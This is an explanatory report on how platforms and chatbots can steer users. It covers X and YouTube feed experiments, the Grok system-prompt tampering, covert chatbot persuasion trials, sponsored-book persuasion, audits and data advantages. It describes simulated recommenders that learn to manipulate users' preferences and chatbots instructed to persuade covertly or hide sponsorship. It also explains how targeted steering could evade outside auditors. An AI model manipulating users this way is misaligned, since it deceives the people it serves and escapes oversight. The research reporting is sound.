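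In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, which lasted seven times as long, X's own engagement-based algorithm changed other opinions but had no such effect. The slight change in attitude came from a ranking rule aimed at that attitude, so it is better evidence of what a feed's owner could do on purpose than of what feeds ordinarily do.

Such an owner might not lose much by reordering feeds. Reordering had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the sample was too small to rule out a commercially important loss. The like rate was 4.2% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 5.0% in their control group. That gap could be due to chance, but it would matter to a platform if it were real.

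A common fear is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) tested this with automated accounts. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then kept watching what the user had watched, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. The difference between that bot's viewing and the others' measures how much the user's own choices contributed.

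On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did, and the gap was larger for users who watched a lot of partisan content. The recommendations therefore moderated these users' viewing, at least in that period. But bots have no opinions, so this method cannot show how the videos affect people's views.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether partisan recommendations polarise people. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube more partisan and found no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. This is evidence against rapid radicalisation, but 23 minutes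 is too short to test the slower process seen on X, where people acquired new sources over weeks.

### Can a system learn to change its users' preferences?

A simple ranking system recommends whatever the user is most likely to respond to now. Some companies have instead used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time, such as the most clicks over several months. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) recounts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a recommender can predict better if it makes its users more predictable.

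A recommender system could get more clicks by changing a user's preferences. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and the system has 30 recommendations to make. If it recommends only left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. But suppose ten right-wing articles would irritate her so much that she would then click on 75% of left-wing ones. If the system recommends those ten first, it can expect one click from them and 15 from the remaining 20 left-wing articles, for a total of 16. A system that maximised only the next click would never use this strategy, because each right-wing article is less likely to be clicked than a left-wing one.

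*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls user tampering *learnable* if a recommender system can earn more reward by changing the user's preferences. The system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences.

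They then trained a system on five simulated users with click rates like those in the example. It used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, then it returned to the user's own side and got the extra clicks. It did this with every user except the centrist.

The researchers had programmed the simulated users to become more polarised when they saw opposing content. The simulation therefore shows that a system can discover this weakness if it exists, but not that real people have it. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it shifted Facebook feeds away from like-minded sources without measurably increasing polarisation. But it increased content from the other side only modestly, so it was a weak test of whether such content polarises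 people.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ask in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* how a company could detect such changes before releasing a system. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ and an item as a list *x*ₜ of the same length. The user's engagement with the item is the product *u*ₜᵀ*x*ₜ, which is high when the two lists match.

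A system that completely rewrote someone's preferences and then satisfied them would score well on engagement, so engagement alone cannot reveal the problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore also value the same items by the preferences the user started with and by those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They treat the second set of preferences as a rough stand-in for how tastes change naturally. The table shows their results for simulated users.

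| System trained for | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but only because it had changed what users wanted. What they consumed was worth about nothing by their initial preferences. The system trained for immediate engagement changed users' preferences in the same direction, but less, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, which gives a company a reason not to adopt it.

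The design of this simulation also partly determines its conclusion. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences behave less randomly, so that steering people towards those preferences would improve the recommender's results. They acknowledge that not all real settings work this way.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that repeated retraining and tuning could have a similar effect without reinforcement learning. Suppose a company tests two versions of its feed every month and keeps the one that earns more money. If one version earns more because it gradually makes users more irritable, the company keeps it, although nobody designed it to do that and the model predicts only the next click.

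None of this has been demonstrated in a real recommender system. YouTube and Meta researchers have published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the incentive is not purely hypothetical. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much real systems influence people's preferences in unwanted ways. The platform experiments described above did not test whether any system had learned to do this.

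The closest real evidence is the change in which accounts people follow on X, which can happen without the system planning it. X's 2026 model predicts 15 actions a user might take, including following a post's author. If following has a positive weight, the system favours posts that are likely to make a lasting change to the user's feed, even though it scores each post only by the immediate reaction it expects.

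A platform could test directly for learned manipulation by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained for either immediate or long-term engagement. After several months, it would give both groups the same randomly ordered feed. If the long-term group's choices had moved further from their starting point, or had become easier to predict, the training objective would be the cause.

### Side effect or political steering?

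The tilt towards conservative posts on X has two possible explanations, which imply different kinds of power. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in attitudes could be a by-product of competition for attention. On this view, the algorithm promotes whatever gets reactions, which happened to be conservative content in the United States in 2023 but might be left-wing content in another country.

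The timing gives this some support. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform. Their own experiment took place about a year before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. The tilt was also small. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts outnumbered them in both.

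The other explanation is that the owner wants the tilt. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, says that earlier versions of the code openly favoured Musk's own posts. He argues that Musk no longer needs to have his views written into the code, because a model trained on reactions learns by itself that anger keeps people on the platform. But if he is right about how the model works, we cannot infer the owner's intentions from its output alone, because a model trained the same way by an owner with no political aims would produce the same feed.

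The distinction also becomes less clear over time. If owners learn that a feed favours one side and could easily correct it but decide not to, they have made a political choice, even if the original tilt was an accident.

Someone with access to X's ranking system could test whether predicted engagement explains its tilt toward conservative posts by comparing conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted probabilities for every user action. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than engagement would be raising them. If they ranked equally, the tilt would come from users' predicted reactions and the weights on them, and the next step would be to find out who chose those weights and why. X has published neither the weights nor the full model behind its live feed, so only X can run this comparison.

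## Can a company steer users through a chatbot in ordinary use?

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes an X user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then turned to the killing of white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok also raised the subject when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

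xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) noted, and it now publishes Grok's system prompts.

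One edit to a prompt can change what a chatbot says to everyone who uses it. But the steering of Grok was crude and lasted only a few hours. Its replies on X are public, so users could compare them and share screenshots. A more careful company would steer private conversations, and only when the topic was relevant. In the best test so far, this kind of steering barely changed political opinions. It seems to work much better when people ask the chatbot to help them choose something.

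### A field experiment on covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026 the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. Two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The third group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or automation.

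The researchers chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible motive for promoting it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to jobs lost to AI.

The hidden instruction had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 0.069), about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36. The researchers also counted support for paying every adult $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The hidden instruction moved that vote by 1 percentage point, indistinguishable from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the hidden instruction's effect was growing.

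### Receiving a message and accepting it

The message failed with some people because they never received it and with others because they received it and were unmoved. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across basic income. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

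The two causes can be separated with a simple calculation. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations, then

average effect = share reached × effect on those reached,

or 0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the effect, if the people it missed would have reacted like the others. That would still be only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

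Timing probably explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have read a sentence about basic income weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is not randomised, because people chose what to talk about. Length may explain much of the rest. The sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

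People whose earlier conversations offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings (1.87 against 0.78), but they were no more persuaded. This is only weak evidence that having more such conversations makes no difference. If each had the same effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the second, and the experiment was too small to detect that.

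An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that hiding the chatbot's aim was not the main obstacle to shifting opinions. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot for about a week. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health and to steer web searches towards supporting evidence. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the basic income instruction. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was no longer detectable. Both experiments hid the chatbot's aim from participants, but in this one the conversations were about the subject of the hidden instruction.

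Velez and colleagues point out that their main result could overstate or understate a company's influence. They studied one issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people for each week with at least ten conversations, and nudged them towards economics. A real company would have fewer chances to persuade users. But the researchers deliberately kept their instruction restrained and did not post-train the models to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form had told them they might encounter persuasive information. A company could also try to move people to the left or right in general, which would give it chances to persuade them in many more conversations.

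### How often people bring up elections

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations.

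These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of users who discuss an election is larger. If every user had 20 conversations a week and election topics were spread evenly across users, about one user in ten would discuss an election in a given week (1 − 0.9949²⁰). The true share is probably lower, because people who follow politics closely are likely to account for many of these conversations. Their opinions also tend to be the hardest to change.

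Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But on judicial races and ballot measures, users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide.

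The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such request. A liberal Democrat in Los Angeles wanted to keep a Republican from advancing in the mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic voting options. It advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that anyone had steered this advice. But when a user asks how to vote, a company that wanted to steer her could do so without having to bring up the subject, and a voter who knows little about a judicial race has few opinions of her own to weigh against the answer. The basic income experiment did not test that situation.

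### Steering a purchase

Shopping experiments come closer to ordinary use, because the user arrives wanting a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

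| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

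Moving sponsored books to the front of the chatbot's list made no clear difference to how often people chose them, but what the chatbot wrote about them nearly tripled that rate compared with the search page. Labels and a warning reduced the rate by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Concealment reduced the chatbot's advantage over search by about half, to 18 points, which is still a large effect. All five models tested gave similar results.

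However, the stakes were low. Most participants in every group swapped their book for a dollar, so many cannot have cared much which book they had picked. People choosing a mortgage would presumably check the advice more carefully. Still, participants whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 points.

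According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisements in ChatGPT reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within 200 days of launch and ran in more than 40 countries by the end of August. OpenAI matches them to the current conversation and, depending on the user's country and settings, to their wider history with ChatGPT. The company says that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also says that it does not currently accept political advertising or place advertisements near conversations about politics or health.

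If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements resemble the neutral placement in the book experiment more than the persuasive chatbot. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* reports modest early results for advertisers, with clickthrough rates as low as 0.91%, against a 6.4% benchmark for Google search. The gap between 26.8% and 61.2% in the book experiment gives a rough idea of what a less scrupulous company could gain by letting sponsors influence its chatbot's answers.

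### Suspicion, warnings and backlash

Even in the restrained political experiment, the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary chatbot did, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations on each. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could drive customers away. The covert group sent about four fewer messages per person over the eight weeks, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers were also paying people to use the service, so message counts are a poor test of whether customers would leave.

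Velez and colleagues also argue that a company would find it difficult to persuade people effectively without being noticed. That fits the evidence on politics, where participants found the open conversation far more biased than a neutral chat. It fits the evidence on shopping less well, because only 22% of participants reported any bias even when the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books. People expect a shop assistant to recommend things, so a recommendation may not arouse suspicion.

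Warning people about AI persuasion can reduce its effect on their political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a model that tried to change their opinion. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Adding to the warning which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

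But participants read the warning just before a single conversation with a model that really was trying to persuade them. Someone who sees the same notice above every chat may stop reading it, as people do with cookie banners. The labels in the book experiment did little, so the result may not hold in other settings.

Political campaigns that use chatbots openly risk losing people's trust. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a hypothetical contact from a campaign. People thought less of the contact if its stated aim was to persuade or if a chatbot would conduct it. Each of these features also reduced trust in the organisation responsible. The study measured reactions to an imagined encounter that disclosed everything, so it is weak evidence about a company that hides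 what it is doing.

### What an outside audit could detect

A single user can hardly recognise careful steering, because one remark about basic income in a chat about taxes looks innocent. Someone who compares many conversations has a much better chance. In the field experiment, steering hardly affected opinions, but the steered chatbot argued its assigned side about 1.2 times per participant, over roughly 65 conversations each, compared with 0.01 times for the ordinary chatbot. In 1,000 such conversations with each chatbot, an auditor would expect about 19 of these arguments from the steered version and probably none from the ordinary one.

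An auditor could ask a chatbot the same set of everyday questions each week, count how often each political subject comes up and which side the answers favour, and look for sudden changes. Companies already run their own tests with fixed questions. Anthropic (2026) used more than 600 election prompts to check whether Claude searched the web when it should. An outside auditor would be more independent, but could detect only that answers had changed, and a company can have honest reasons for updating a model. Published system prompts, like Grok's, can help explain a change, unless the company made it through post-training, which doesn't alter the prompt.

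Personalisation makes steering harder to detect. A chatbot that remembers its users gives different people different answers for good reasons, so a difference between two accounts is not suspicious in itself. A company could also steer only certain people, such as undecided voters in one district, and an auditor with a new account would never see it. Suppose the steering applies only to users with a particular combination of ten independent yes-or-no characteristics, each of which half the population has. A randomly constructed test account would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it.

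Volunteers could give auditors their real conversations, which would at least include the steered ones. But the auditors would also need to know what the chatbot would have written to the same person without the hidden instruction. Velez and colleagues could find this out because they ran the platform. While designing the experiment, they replayed participants' real messages under different instructions and compared the replies. An outsider would need the company's model, its instructions and the user's stored history to do the same. Encrypting that history or keeping it on the user's phone protects the user from the company, but it also means an auditor can't see it unless the user agrees to share it.

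## Do firms with more behavioural data gain a lasting lead?

More behavioural data gives a firm an advantage, but in experiments on search and news the advantage shrinks quickly once a rival has a moderate amount of data. It persists for rare searches and unusual users, and where data goes out of date within days. A firm needs a large daily audience to keep up in those areas, so that audience is harder to replace than a store of old records.

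### The feedback loop

A firm uses records of how people use its service to predict what they want and improve the service, which attracts more users and produces more records. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which this loop ends in monopoly. User data make it cheaper to improve a product, so a small rival with a clever idea has to spend more than the leader would to develop it, and the leader can then copy the result cheaply. Investors foresee this and refuse to fund the rival, so the leader has little reason to innovate either.

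Diminishing returns to data work against the loop. Suppose a firm is estimating how often people click on an item, and the true rate is 5%. After *n* views, the standard error of its estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95/*n*), or about 0.22/√*n*. The table compares a leader with a rival that has a hundredth as much data.

| Item | Leader's views | Leader's error | Rival's views | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
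| Popular | 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 10,000 | 0.2 points |
| Rare | 1,000 | 0.7 points | 10 | 6.9 points |

The rival's error is ten times the leader's in both rows. The rival's error of 0.2 points on the popular item is small enough for most purposes, but on the rare item the rival cannot tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

### Returns to data in search

Klein and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 searches with different amounts of its past click data, from 0.1% to all of it. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of the searches on a seven-point scale, without knowing where each set of results came from.

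For popular searches, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare searches, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. These rare searches, each made about once a week in the sample, made up 74% of traffic.

The experiment shows that more data would have helped Cliqz. It doesn't show that Google's data would have made Cliqz as good as Google, because Google's algorithm may also be better at rare searches. Soon afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing. The experiment also predates chatbots that search the web, so it could not measure their effect. A language model may understand a question that nobody has asked before, which would make old clicks less valuable.

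Klein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen at a smaller Chinese search engine that received data from the market leader. When the researchers cut off the data, the clickthrough rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The data helped, but the smaller firm's suggestions still worked without them.

### Returns to data in news

A search engine can often do well without knowing who is searching, but news recommendation depends more on the individual. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, ran a field experiment of more than 20 weeks on the homepage of a major German news outlet. On each visit, the homepage randomly showed readers either the editor's order or a version in which an algorithm could replace the fourth article and reorder those below it.

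The algorithm's choice of fourth article received about 4% more clicks than the editor's. It did worse than the editor for readers it had little data on, but 18.5% better for readers with 50 visits. The gain from further visits soon became small.

Then, for one week, a coding error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data on what each reader had clicked. It fell behind the editor, though by less for readers with long histories. This suggests that a competitor who obtained the outlet's whole archive would still soon fall behind without readers of its own. But news changes unusually fast, and data on someone's taste in shoes or films probably stay useful for longer.

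Having more users improved the recommendations only for readers with near-average tastes. In *New research examines algorithms vs editors* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), Sen concluded that data can give a news organisation some advantage but that it "doesn't seem to be a runaway hit".

### Returns to data in advertising

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which covered more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It tested what Meta's advertising would lose without off-site data, the records of what people do on other companies' websites and apps. To use such data, a shop adds a piece of Meta's code, called a pixel, to its site. The pixel sends Meta a record of who bought something, and Meta's software learns from these records to show the shop's advertisements to people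 who are likely to buy.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues switched a small fraction of each campaign's traffic to a version that targeted people likely to click on the advertisement, an action Meta can observe on its own apps. In both versions, they withheld the advertisement from a random group so that they could count only the customers it had won (*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers*, 2023, a presentation of an earlier draft).

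The median cost of gaining an additional customer was $38.16 with off-site data and $49.93 without it, an increase of 31%. Small advertisers lost the most without the data.

Meta had the same information about each person in both versions, but in one it lost the record of who went on to buy, which is the outcome its model was supposed to predict. So the 31% measures the value of feedback on results rather than of a more detailed profile. Political campaigns rarely get such feedback, as Rand pointed out, so a lead in selling products may not carry over to elections.

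Meta also does not have exclusive access to off-site data, because Google, TikTok, Snapchat and others offer their own pixels and a shop can install several. The estimate, from a team that included a Meta employee, also holds everything else constant. If all advertisers lost these data at once, ad prices might fall, and platforms might find other ways to target ads.

### Why large models favour large firms

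Meta's own figures suggest that it can still get more value from its data by using bigger models. According to Meta (2025), its advertising model GEM raised conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta (2026) credits a later ranking model with 3% more conversions on Instagram among the users it targeted. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes a cumulative rise of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook to models that learn from the order of people's actions, together with other improvements. We can't add these figures together because they may overlap. Meta also does not say how many of the extra conversions would have happened anyway.

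Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM has trillions of parameters and trains on several thousand chips, and that the computing power used to train it quadrupled in 12 months. Meta says performance improves log-linearly with computing power and shows "no signs of saturation". Log-linear means that each doubling of computing power brings the same improvement, so each improvement takes twice as much additional computing power as the one before. Performance can therefore keep improving steadily while returns diminish steeply.

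The larger a company's revenue, the more it can profitably spend on improving its predictions. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A model improvement that raised revenue by 1% would add about $650 million a quarter. A company a hundredth of the size would gain $6.5 million from the same improvement, but would pay about as much to train the model. Even if both companies had plenty of data, only the larger one could afford to keep improving its model.

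### Other people's data

Users cannot easily shrink a firm's lead by withholding their own data, because the firm can use other people's data to predict what they will do. Kasy's example of the health insurer illustrates this effect, called a data externality. In another example, from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Wernerfelt's study, a stranger will see an advertisement for shoes you bought if Facebook's software treats the two of you as similar.

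A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose a woman shares nothing, but *n* other people do. Her taste has a correlation of *r* with each of theirs, and theirs have the same correlation with one another. The share of the variation in her taste that the others' data can predict is then

R² = *n* r² / (1 + (*n* − 1) r).

With *r* = 0.5, one other person's data predict 25% of the variation, ten people's 45%, and a thousand people's almost 50%. Adding more people cannot raise the share above 50%, because the rest of the variation is specific to her. If she is less typical and *r* is 0.1, the limit is 10%. The German news experiment is consistent with this, since data on other readers helped only with those whose tastes were close to average.

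If other people's data have already revealed half of what a company wants to know about a person, her own data are worth less to the company, and she has less privacy left to protect by refusing to share them. In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar showed that these data externalities lower the price of data and lead people to share more than is good for them collectively.

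### Learning about users and steering them

Better prediction is only one way for a firm to gain from its position. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure the other way, which is to change what users do. They define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(*u*), z_f(*u*))].

Here *U* is the set of users, *F* is the set of actions the firm can take, z(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and z_f(*u*) is what the same user would do if the firm took action *f*, such as changing its ranking. The function "dist" measures how different the two behaviours are, and E averages over chance. The formula averages this difference across all users for each action, and "sup" takes the largest of those averages.

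Suppose a video site wants to predict whether each viewer will watch football or cookery tonight. If 60% watch football, predicting football for everyone is wrong 40% of the time. A better model of each viewer's history could cut the error to 25%. The site could instead start a football match automatically on every screen. If 90% then watched football, predicting football for everyone would be wrong only 10% of the time.

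| Strategy | Error on current behaviour | Change due to steering | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict football for everyone | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Learn each viewer's taste | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| Start football automatically and predict it | 40% | −30 points | 10% |

The third strategy makes the most accurate predictions, although the site has learned nothing about its viewers. If the autoplay makes nobody less likely to watch football, it raises the average viewer's probability of watching by 0.3, so the site's performative power over this choice is at least 0.3. Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a firm can gain by steering rather than learning is proportional to its performative power. A firm with none can do no better than fit its model to the behaviour it already sees.

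Performative power is defined by the largest effect a firm could have, so the effect of any one action gives a minimum. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average. The experiment on X's feed can be read the same way. Among users who started on the chronological feed, the share following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, so X's performative power over that outcome was at least 0.037 for this group.

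In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopolist has the most performative power when it can treat each user differently, and competition reduces that power. Users change their behaviour only as long as the service is worth more to them than the alternative, so two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no performative power. Real social media feeds are far from perfect substitutes, because someone who leaves X loses her followers and the accounts she follows. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm. A navigation app that can send each driver down a different road has a lot of power, but it may use that power to keep drivers away from a flood.

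### Exploiting users' mistakes

Better data can help or harm users, depending partly on how quickly they notice their mistakes. This is the central result of a theoretical model in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025). In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are.

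The working paper *A model of behavioral manipulation* assumes that AI lets a platform identify "glossy" products, which users overrate until the gloss wears off. According to a summary of the paper, the platform can do this by observing similar users. In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi gives impulse buying as an example of a weakness that platforms can predict.

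A simplified example shows why it matters how long a customer takes to notice that a product is worth less than it seems. A platform can offer a woman one of two ten-week subscriptions. The plain one costs £8 a week and is worth £10 a week to her. The glossy one costs £12 a week and seems to be worth £14, but is really worth £4, and she will cancel once she notices. The plain subscription earns the platform £80. If she takes three weeks to notice, the glossy one earns only £36, so the platform offers the plain one and she comes out £20 ahead. If she takes eight weeks, the glossy one earns £96, so the platform offers that one and she loses £64.

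So better data help users when gloss fades quickly, because the platform then does best by finding them good products, but harm them when gloss lasts. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a larger range of products makes manipulation worse, since it gives the platform more low-quality, glossy products to offer. But the model has only one platform, so no competitor can win customers with a better product. It also doesn't show how common long-lasting gloss is in practice. Buyers soon notice that a pair of shoes hurts, for example, but may take decades to notice that a pension fund charges too much.

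### Personalised pricing

Personalised pricing lets firms profit directly from prediction. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra measured this gain through experiments at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter, reported in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). The company quoted randomly chosen prices to businesses considering a subscription. The researchers used the responses to work out a price for each kind of customer, then tested these prices on new customers.

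The best single price would have earned 55% more profit than the company's existing price of $99 a month. Personalised prices would have earned 86% more than the existing price, or about 19% more than the best single one. So almost two-thirds of the gain came from experimenting with prices, which requires no personal data. Personalisation left customers worse off as a group, but over 60% benefited because those less willing to pay received lower prices. These customers were businesses, and shoppers might react differently, especially if they found out a neighbour had paid less.

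Detailed behavioural data may matter more for pricing than for persuasion. The economist Benjamin Shiller (2020) estimated how much more profit Netflix could have made by setting individual prices. Basing prices on demographic facts would have raised its profit by well under 1%, while basing them on web-browsing histories would have raised it by about 13%. The estimates came from a simulation with old data, and nobody tested whether customers would have accepted the prices.

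Competition limits these gains too. A seller can charge a customer close to the most she would pay only if no rival offers her the same thing for less. Personalised pricing is therefore most profitable for firms that already have few rivals. Some governments now regulate personalised pricing.

### Can rivals catch up?

Rivals can already obtain some of what a leading firm has. Hackenburg's team trained a small open model to be as persuasive as an older release of GPT-4o, and Ye's team openly released Chiron, a model for predicting behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can run such models, but they don't include records of each user's recent behaviour.

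Courts and regulators can order a firm to share its behavioural data. Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on searches and clicks. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first version left out more than 90% of distinct searches, because Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data came out once a quarter, were four and a half months old on average, and found hardly any buyers.

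The experiments would predict that outcome, because Google's filter removed the rare searches, for which Cliqz most needed data, and kept the popular ones, for which Cliqz already had five times as much as it could use. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to provide far more detailed records every day, for up to five years, at a price based on the cost of sharing them. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that providers of AI chatbots that search the web can also apply for these records.

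Google has appealed against the European Commission's requirement to share search data, objecting that it would have to hand over private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but helping rivals does conflict with protecting privacy. Rare searches are the most useful to rivals and also the most likely to identify someone, for example because they combine a name with an illness.

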